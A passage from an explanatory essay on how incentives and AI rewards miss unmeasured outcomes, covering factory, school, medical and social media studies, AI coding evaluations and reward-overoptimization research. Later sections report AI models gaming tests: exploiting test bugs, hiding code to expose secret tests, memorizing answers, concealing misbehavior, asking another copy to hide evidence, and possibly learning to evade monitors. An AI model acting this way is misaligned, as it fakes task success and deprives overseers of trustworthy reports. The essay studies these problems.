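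Several of the examples they cite fit this explanation. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, though, managers could observe the quality of the work, and a bonus for output did not reduce quality. In a well-known study of a company that installed car windshields, workers earned a piece rate but had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. When an economics journal paid its referees to submit reports before a deadline, the reports came in faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their comments to the authors, who did not, became slightly shorter.

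People therefore often protect unrewarded work when someone can trace the work to them. They also respond to more than pay. In the Chinese factories, an encouraging letter with no money attached raised output by 9%, and the effect lasted for the whole experiment.

Reputation doesn't restrain a system trained only on reward, so studies of workers whose employer could see the quality of their work may underestimate the risk here. The secret inspections are a closer comparison. Developers can still provide some of the same protection by watching for problems and correcting them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, though only after the public was using it.

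### Teacher bonuses in Kenya

A Kenyan trial found neither harm nor any wider benefit. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer) studied a program that rewarded primary school teachers for their students' test scores and penalized them when students missed the exams. The researchers randomly chose 50 of 100 schools in a rural area for the program and used the other 50 as controls (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer 2012, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*).

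Students in the program schools scored higher on the exams that determined their teachers' rewards, but not on unrelated exams. More of the enrolled students took the exams, though the dropout rate didn't change. Teachers held more test preparation sessions, but they did not come to school more often or set more homework.

Learning outside the rewarded exams therefore did not change. Because the comparison is with randomly chosen schools in the same area, a general change in Kenyan education can't explain the result. An official who looked only at the rewarded exams would have thought that students had learned more. Before the program, higher scores on those exams probably indicated better learning in general, but the increase the bonus produced did not.

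An unrelated exam can show whether learning carries over to other questions, but it is probably a poor measure of the curiosity and creative thinking that opponents of such bonuses want to protect.

### Rewarded and unrewarded care in British general practice

In April 2004, the United Kingdom began paying family doctors for meeting targets such as recording a patient's blood pressure. The program, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, accounted for up to a quarter of their income. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to test whether doctors neglected care that the program didn't reward. They followed 23 rewarded activities and 19 unrewarded ones. For each, they projected the trend from before the program forward and compared it with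 what doctors did after the program began.

In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities rose significantly above their projections, while unrewarded care as a whole stayed on trend. By the third year, unrewarded measurements and tests were 5.6% below their projected level, and seven of the nine activities in that group were significantly below their projections. Four of the ten unrewarded prescribing activities were also below their projections.

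Unrewarded care continued to improve after 2004, but more slowly than the earlier trend predicted. Whether the payments harmed it depends on whether the earlier pace would have continued without them. The program began across the country at once, so there were no practices outside it to compare with. Doran and colleagues did test the projection method on the years before the program and found only small errors.

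A later review, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason for doubt. It combined results for many more rewarded activities with those for the same 19 unrewarded ones. The typical rewarded activity was 6.1 percentage points above its projection after one year but 0.7 points above it after three. The typical unrewarded activity matched its projection after one year and was 1.9 points below it after three. Improvement may have been slowing everywhere as practices ran out of easy gains. If so, part of the shortfall in unrewarded care would have occurred without the payments.

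A general slowdown probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall in unrewarded care. For simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure, unrewarded care was 4.3 points below its projection after three years, while rewarded care was 0.6 points above. The evidence therefore suggests some harm, but not a large amount.

The program had mixed effects on other things it did not reward. Some studies in the review found that rewarding an activity for one group of patients led doctors to do more of it for others, as happened with advice on giving up smoking. But patients reported slightly worse continuity of care after the program began. These results are compatible. A practice that sets up a routine for recording who smokes can use it for everyone with little extra work, but meeting targets takes time that doctors could spend on a patient's other concerns.

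Even for rewarded care, better records did not always mean better treatment. Blood pressure readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and tended to be right at the target. Evidence from outside the practices' own records was mixed. By the third year, hospital admissions preventable by good care for the covered conditions had fallen by 7.7% compared with unrelated admissions, though other health programs may have contributed. Deaths from the covered conditions fell no faster than in a matched set of other countries.

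When the government stopped paying for 31 of the activities, the typical one fell 10.7 points below its expected level within a year and was 12.8 points below after three. Where data exist on both the original gain and the later loss, the loss was generally at least as large. The payments may have weakened doctors' own motivation, or practices may have stopped recording some of the care they still gave. Ho and colleagues recommend that such programs use independent measurements where possible, instead of the data that practices report to get paid.

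### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies train ranking algorithms to predict what users will do. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. None of the ten directly measures whether the user is glad to have seen the tweet.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users that question. In February 2023, 806 people in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

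The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.24 would move a tweet from the middle of the chronological feed to about the 59th percentile, and one of 0.47 would move it to about the 68th. People felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but slightly happier too.

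The effect on satisfaction depended on whether the tweets were political. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. A company that surveyed its users about their feeds as a whole might have found a small improvement and missed the decline for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site.

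The chronological feed is a reasonable comparison because Twitter let people choose it, but the algorithm influences it too. People tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and they may learn to write the kinds of tweets it promotes. The audit could therefore understate the algorithm's long-term effect. But Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarization over periods of up to three months. The participants in the Twitter audit were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. The results describe the algorithm in early 2023, a few months before Twitter became X.

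Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. Each person had rated about 20 tweets, and a tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and it made people happier.

Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted to read made the feed less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. The feed contained less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other side, apparently because many people did not mind insults directed at their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such insults, the feed contained far fewer of them and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

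The simulation rearranged about 20 tweets, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. Nobody used the resulting feed for as long as a month, and no algorithm could have learned to influence people's answers. The simulation is encouraging evidence for asking users directly, but it doesn't establish how such a feed would work on a whole platform.

### Code that passes its tests

Software development offers a similar comparison for AI agents. A developer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Automated tests can check whether the new code gives the right results on chosen inputs, so AI companies can use them as a reward. The tests don't check whether another programmer can read the code or whether the documentation is good.

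In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked both whether an AI agent's code passed tests and whether it was ready to merge. The agent, built on the early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the tests used for scoring, so it couldn't write code just to satisfy them. It passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time. Reviewers examined 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge.

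| Problem found in review | Among 11 submissions that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the code worked but a poor predictor of the code's other qualities. With only four passing submissions, METR could not rule out a moderate link between passing and those qualities. METR also estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task. The projects have unusually strict standards, and the agent had only basic tools.

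In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they normally would. Five models wrote the pull requests, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

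METR used this figure to adjust for how much reviewers disagree. For example, a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests. Roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Maintainers rejected some submissions for poor style and readability, and some because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could in principle detect. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. However, maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

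These studies compare two ways of judging the same code, so the gap is evidence that tests leave out things maintainers value. It isn't evidence that training on tests made those things worse, because the studies don't compare a model trained to pass tests with a similar model trained some other way.

Code quality seems to have risen along with test scores. According to METR, the main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, although 61 of its submissions passed the tests, compared with 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models with similar test results can therefore differ in ways the tests don't measure. Other parts of their training presumably account for the difference, but the companies haven't published enough about their methods to identify which.

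Companies have since released several newer generations of models, and some have started to measure what the tests missed. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin, introduced in June 2026. The benchmark is meant to assess whether a maintainer would merge the code, and its criteria include test quality, style and whether the change stays within its task. If this kind of score is reliable, developers can train on it. Mergeability would then be a measured outcome, though the score would still be a proxy for code that serves its users well.

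### After the merge

A maintainer's approval can also be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents claimed would make software faster. Of 30 such changes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, while 9 had no significant benefit or made performance worse. Of the 28 changes that included tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests gave the maintainer no evidence that the change had worked.

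Evidence on how often developers later reverse agents' changes is more favorable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents, dated December 2024 to July 2025, with a matched set from people. Developers later reversed 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people. Results varied between companies, however, and human reviewers asked for changes most often on GitHub Copilot's pull requests. A low reversal rate is good evidence only to the extent that someone would have noticed the faults.

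METR's 2025 reviewers found too few tests in nearly every submission, but more recent merged code doesn't have the same weakness. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese (2026) studied 114,134 pull requests merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java projects. The odds that a pull request added tests were about 1.5 times as high when an agent had helped as when there was no sign of one. In the 95 projects that could be built and run, tests covered about as much of the new code in both groups. But among pull requests that contained only tests, agents' tests covered less of the code they ran.

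The two results need not conflict. METR reviewed whatever an agent produced alone, while Milanese studied code that developers had worked on with an agent and maintainers had accepted. Better models may explain part of the difference, and people may have added missing tests or rejected the worst submissions. METR's unfiltered submissions are more informative for a company that wants to know how its reward has affected a model.

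### The cases that researchers can study

In all of these cases, researchers found a way to measure what the incentive had missed. The factory researchers used secret inspectors, the Kenyan researchers had unrelated exams, and METR paid maintainers to review code. The researchers in the arrhythmia trial could count deaths, which revealed that two drugs were harmful. Studies like these can't cover outcomes that nobody can measure even afterward.

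The British research shows how much this can exclude. Doran and colleagues began with 428 possible indicators of good care and kept 42. They dropped some because practices' electronic records didn't contain the necessary data. They also wanted to study unrewarded results for patients, comparable to controlled blood pressure, but found no suitable example. The 19 unrewarded indicators were therefore all things that doctors did and recorded. Strictly speaking, they were omitted outcomes that the government could have paid for.

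This selection may make harm look rarer than it is. Managers might check work that leaves a record, and Hong and colleagues' explanation of the earlier studies implies that people take more care with such work. People may therefore neglect outcomes that leave no record most of all.

Researchers' choices about what to study may bias the evidence toward finding harm. Milli and colleagues set out to test whether engagement ranking promotes hostile content, and METR suspected that automated tests overstated how useful agents were. People are more likely to make a difficult measurement when they already suspect a problem, so cases where omitting an outcome does no harm may receive less attention.

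More studies of the same kind would not settle how often incentives harm the outcomes they leave out. Suppose incentives leave out 100 outcomes, and researchers later manage to measure 40 of them and find harm in 10, or 25%. The true rate across all 100 would be 50% if 40 of the remaining 60 outcomes also suffered, but 15% if only 5 did. Repeating the 40 measurements with larger samples would make the 25% more precise without showing how many of the other 60 suffered.

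## Does the gap close or widen as systems grow more capable?

AI systems improve much faster than factory workers or doctors do, and designers disagree about how this affects outcomes that the reward leaves out. Some expect a more capable system to work out what people meant and act on it. Others expect it to find more ways to raise its score while making the unmeasured outcomes worse.

These expectations concern two different things, understanding an outcome and pursuing it. A system understands an outcome if it can predict how its actions affect the outcome and what people would think of the result. It pursues the outcome if training has made it choose actions that improve the outcome. A language model can explain why late braking frightens passengers. If a company trained the same model to drive and rewarded it only for speed, the model might brake late and still be able to give that explanation.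 Evidence that more capable systems understand more outcomes therefore doesn't show that they will pursue them.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimized for a learned reward. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The gold model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those choices, optimized a language model to score well on one of the smaller models, and then used the gold model to rate its answers.

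They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the language model from its initial behavior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and wrote d for its square root. The gold score then followed two simple curves:

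best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is roughly how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly the gains shrink as d grows. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero when d is 4. Halving β doubles both the peak score and the d at which it occurs. The small reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak.

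Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They think β mostly reflects answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so the language model could gain more from them before quality fell. In a comparison of only two sizes, a larger language model did not make overoptimization worse. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves may break down for models that, unlike theirs, can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

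The experiment measures what the language model pursued, since nobody tested whether it understood what the gold model scored highly. Both reward models had the full text of every answer, so no measurement was missing, and the small one's mistakes came from imperfect learning. A larger reward model can reduce mistakes of that kind, but it would not supply a missing measurement.

### Later tests of the curve

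*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Removing the reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

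σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the designer allows, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of quality among possible answers, and p the share of those answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit. To double the useful K, the designer has to roughly square the number of comparisons, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, peak quality grew about as the formula predicts. The researchers selected among existing answers or reweighted them, so they did not test the rule on a model in training, and no people judged the answers.

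This rule suggests that human feedback will have trouble keeping up if stronger training methods push K up. But the proof assumes that the original language model has no information about which answers are better, and that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. Optimists are counting on models that have already learned a good deal about what people like, and such a model could exceed the limit.

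Later work also complicates the finding that better reward models help. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, with other models judging which of two stories was better. Larger judges generally helped. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judge that answered at once produced the better writer.

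With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating on a chess-style scale rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a writer trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had reached 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. The gold model matched Reddit users' votes on only 79% of the story pairs held back to test it. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to choose a judge solely by its accuracy on a fixed test.

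Size doesn't guarantee a robust reward model either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight published reward models on pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one altered to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion. The models came from different families, so this doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who varied size and kept the rest of the method the same.

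### Sudden drops as agents improve

In Gao and colleagues' curves, quality declines smoothly, which gives a developer some warning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where the decline wasn't smooth. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, with the largest at least 100 times the size of the smallest.

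In one simulation, a network controlled a car joining a highway. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, everyone slows to 50 miles per hour. If it stops on the ramp forever, the others drive at 55, and the average over all 20 cars is just over 52. Small networks merged, but large ones learned to stop the car and leave its passengers stuck. Tests on small networks would not have revealed this behavior.

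As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards, abruptly in four cases. Four of the nine included the right outcomes but weighted them wrongly, and the true reward fell for only one of these. It fell for four of the other five, which replaced an outcome, omitted one or measured only part of the road. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish how common such failures are, but the pattern suggests that a missing outcome is more dangerous than a badly weighted one.

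The reward in the pandemic simulation counted public health and the economy but not the political damage from restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up, and kept both illness and average restrictions low. People living under such a policy would have seen severe rules and little sign of disease. By contrast, more capability helped in the Atari game, where the reward was for staying alive without shooting. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score that the designer cared about.

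Pan and colleagues measured how well systems pursued their reward, but those systems could not understand what it was for. A network that receives only positions and speeds can't work out that commuters want to get home. Language models may be different. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) partly addresses this possibility by training language models in small grid worlds described in text, with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the safety score, and sometimes lowered it. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 14 billion parameters, but these are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the most capable systems.

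### A perfect optimizer with an imperfect reward

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models an agent at the limit of capability, which knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward is an imperfect proxy and is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on results, not on the actions that led to them.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One is controlled by a random neural network and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a random reward, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two robots. A perfect agent falls below this threshold unless its reward meets their lower bound in bits.

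A small example, adapted from one of theirs, illustrates why competence is the danger. Suppose that only 1% of conceivable outcomes are safe, but 90% of policies lead to a safe one, because most actions leave the world roughly as it is. The designer gives a high reward to 100 outcomes that she knows are safe, and each has one chance in 1,000 of being attainable. The chance that the agent can attain at least one of them is

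1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

If the agent can't reach any of the outcomes the designer identified as safe, it picks the highest-scoring outcome it can reach, which is safe only 1% of the time. Overall, the outcome is safe about 10% of the time, compared with 90% for a policy chosen at random. If the designer had identified 3,000 safe outcomes, the agent would reach a safe one about 95% of the time.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent can make an incomplete reward useful. The limited agent maximizes

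λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from uninformed behavior)

where λ sets how hard it optimizes. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ give better results than uninformed behavior, as long as the uninformed policies are not all equally good. This resembles the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. But the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, and a designer would still have to find them.

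The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent can generalize only so far from one outcome to another, and that the value of outcomes gives no information about which ones the agent can attain. It also assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, so it does not cover a company that keeps correcting the reward. It also doesn't establish what happens when a company stops training and releases a system with fixed parameters, as most do. Such a system no longer explicitly maximizes a reward, though it might behave as if it did.

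The theorem's most important assumption for this dispute is that the agent pursues the proxy. The agent understands the world perfectly, but it would still choose its policy by the proxy even if it also knew what the designer wanted. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question.

### Cheating on tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can investigate this with coding tests, where they can often tell whether a model solved a problem or exploited the test. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed.

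| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set of tools. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. If a developer had used these scores as a reward without detecting the cheating, training would have reinforced it.

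METR was measuring capability, but the cheating is evidence about what the model pursues. The model also concealed misbehavior, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. This suggests it could predict that people would object, so it probably didn't cheat because it failed to understand. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

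Other results suggest that the gap narrows as models grow more capable. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. Hidden tests then checked whether features that worked separately also worked together, as the specification required. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller.

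The gap was larger on longer tasks. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting agents work longer did not reliably close it. Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, but it also includes honest failure. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorized answers, but an agent that tried to build a working compiler and failed could also add to the gap. A smaller gap may therefore mean that stronger models are better programmers, with no change in what they pursue.

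*EvilGenie* (2025) found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems exploited the tests less often, though it found no significant trend over time across all models. By contrast, *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used coding problems whose tests no honest solution could pass, and found that stronger models generally cheated more.

These findings are compatible, because a model that can solve a problem has less reason to cheat on it. Suppose a weak model solves 40% of problems honestly and cheats on 20% of the rest, or 12% of all problems. A stronger model solves 90% honestly and cheats on 50% of the rest, or 5% of all problems. The overall cheating rate has fallen by more than half, but the rate on problems the model can't solve has risen from 20% to 50%. *EvilGenie* acknowledges that exploitation may simply have moved to harder tasks. METR's tasks included some very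 long ones, where honest success is less likely.

### When a model understands but does not exploit

Some better evidence for the optimistic side comes from impossible problems, where better programming can't explain a fall in the rate of exploits. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, that model exploited 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, against 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged exploits, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. The prompt cut the newer model's rate by almost half and the older one's by only a sixth, so the newer model was better at acting on the developer's stated wishes. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than the company's more capable recent models, though this refers to alignment in general and not to exploiting tests.

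These rates measure the models' behavior, which probably improved partly because of how Anthropic trained them, so they don't establish that capability alone reduces exploitation. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played repeated games of Wordle in a setting where they could find the hidden solution. Three learned to exploit this, often after several games, and almost always repeated it afterward. The other two never did. A model has to find an exploit before it can use it, so these two may have behaved well or may just not have found it.

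*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities by measuring how well a model understands what an automated grader will accept, separately from whether it exploits the grader. Exploits appeared only in models large enough to show this understanding. Further training to follow instructions increased the understanding in all three model families tested; in Llama 3, it rose from 0.65 to 0.82 on the study's scale. Safety training could partly suppress the exploits without removing the understanding behind them. A model can therefore come to understand the grader better while exploiting it less, but that understanding would make it better at exploiting the grader if later training rewarded it for doing so.

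A low rate of visible exploits could also mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might only be better at evading monitors. METR says a test before release can't settle whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

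## How a designer can tell that reward should not be used

No validated procedure seems to exist for deciding when to keep reward out of a system's training. Knox said in the 2024 lecture that no best practices exist yet even for the easier task of writing an aligned reward. The procedure Shi and Knox have since proposed assumes every objective has a measurable proxy, so a designer who follows it would never conclude that reward is the wrong tool.

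Most designers work by trial and error. They write a reward, train a system, watch what it does, then change the reward and train again. In a survey that Knox reports, 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. Trial and error exposes only the faults a designer can see in the system's behavior. If a self-driving car trains in a simulator with no passengers, the designer can repeat the cycle a hundred times without learning that late braking frightens people.

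Experts also make mistakes when nothing is hidden. Knox describes a study in which experts wrote rewards for a simulated creature that needs food and water. When the food and water were far apart, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy did the task badly. Most (83%) had ranked single situations from good to bad and assigned rewards in that order, without working out what the rewards would add up to over a whole run. Simple checks on the totals can catch such mistakes, and designers can adapt the checks to look for unmeasured outcomes.

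### Comparing a crash with a parked car

The preference test takes two trajectories that everyone would put in the same order and checks whether their returns give that order. Knox's example is a reward that gives a car 1 point for each step of progress and deducts 1 point for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes has a return of 4 − 1 = 3. A car that stays parked has a return of 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher.

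Knox and colleagues applied this test to published research on driving. They reviewed 19 papers, studied the rewards in 10 of them closely, and could do the calculation for 9. They compared a drive that went well until the car crashed halfway to its destination with a car left safely parked. The drive that ended in a crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards.

The indifference test compares a reward's break-even crash risk, at which it is indifferent between driving and staying parked, with the risk that people accept. The two rewards that passed the preference test failed this one. One of the two rewards was for crossing intersections. It gave 1 point for a successful crossing and deducted 10 for a collision, along with a small charge for time. If the charge for time is ignored, the reward is indifferent when

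p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 0

which gives a success rate p of 10/11. The reward therefore favors attempting the crossing as long as the car crashes less than once in 11 attempts.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even under the most cautious one, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would have been acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply, but without it, six of the remaining eight still fail the first test and all eight fail the second. The rewards came from research papers, so the results don't establish what companies use in cars on public roads.

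One objection is that a realistic crash penalty could stop a car from learning, because an untrained car crashes so often that staying parked would earn more reward than driving. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The test should also use the rewards the learning algorithm actually receives. Some algorithms clip every reward to a fixed range, and if that range is −1 to 1, a million-point crash penalty becomes a penalty of 1.

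Failing either test proves that the reward has a fault, but passing both is much weaker evidence that it has none, because the tests cover only the trajectories the designer thought to compare.

### Comparing two rides that differ only in fear

Before any training, a designer who suspects that the reward omits an outcome can write two trajectories that differ only in that outcome and compare their returns. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar test for behavior that has already gone wrong, which is to change the bad trajectory just enough to remove the fault and see whether its return falls.

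Suppose two rides take 20 minutes on the same route. In the first, the car slows early and the passenger stays calm. In the second, it brakes late, just gently enough to count as smooth, and the passenger is frightened. Passengers prefer the first ride. The reward deducts 0.1 points per minute and adds a bonus for smoothness, so both rides get the same return.

The designer should then compare the logs. Here they differ because the car recorded when it started to brake. A reward term for early braking might therefore help. If the logs were the same too, no new term would help.

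A tie also means that the reward gives no weight to the passenger's calm. If the late-braking ride arrives one second sooner, it scores about 0.002 points higher. The designer can ask passengers whether they would accept the fright to save a second. Since a ride can frighten someone in several ways, the designer needs a separate pair of rides for each. A reward might penalize swerving, for example, but not late braking.

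With many pairs, a designer can use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the score that helped some of the Lunar Lander participants tune their weights. Muslimani and colleagues define it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of trajectories that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 to 1. The person does not have to rank every trajectory.

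A reward can score well even if it leaves an outcome unmeasured. Suppose a passenger has a preference in all 100 pairs, and 20 of the pairs differ only in calm. If the reward ranks the other 80 correctly and ties those 20, it scores 80 / √(100 × 80), or 0.89. A reward with no ties that gets 5 of the 100 pairs wrong scores almost the same, 0.90. The designer should therefore check X₀ as well as the score.

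With real rides the ties would probably disappear. Two rides are never quite the same length, so a reward that ignores calm would still rank the 20 pairs. If fear were unrelated to length, it would get about 10 right by luck. The score would then be 0.80, and the 10 wrong answers would look like ordinary errors in the weights. Pairs written for the test avoid this problem.

### Criteria for challenging a deployment

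A reward can ignore an outcome without doing much harm, so the designer also needs to judge the setting. The most developed criteria come from research on programs that predict what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and base a decision on the prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls this predictive optimization. Like reward designers, the developers of these programs often can't measure the outcome they care about. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes how data scientists have to build a proxy from whatever is available when no data set records what they want to predict, such as a patient's need for care.

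Wang and colleagues list seven flaws. Most of them have a counterpart in systems trained by reward.

| Flaw | Example from Wang and colleagues | Counterpart in a system trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | High bail, set because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, can make reoffending more likely | Often weaker, since the system can learn from the results of its own actions |
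| The target differs from what matters | A health program predicted patients' costs in place of their needs | A proxy stands in for the unmeasured outcome |
| The training data don't match the setting | In some places, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in a risk tool's data | The car trains in a simulator without passengers |
| People's futures are hard to predict | A tool for detecting sepsis did much worse in hospitals than its maker had claimed | A forecast of bus ridership may be wrong |
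| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | A court risk tool had different false alarm rates for different groups | A good average can hide harm to nervous passengers |
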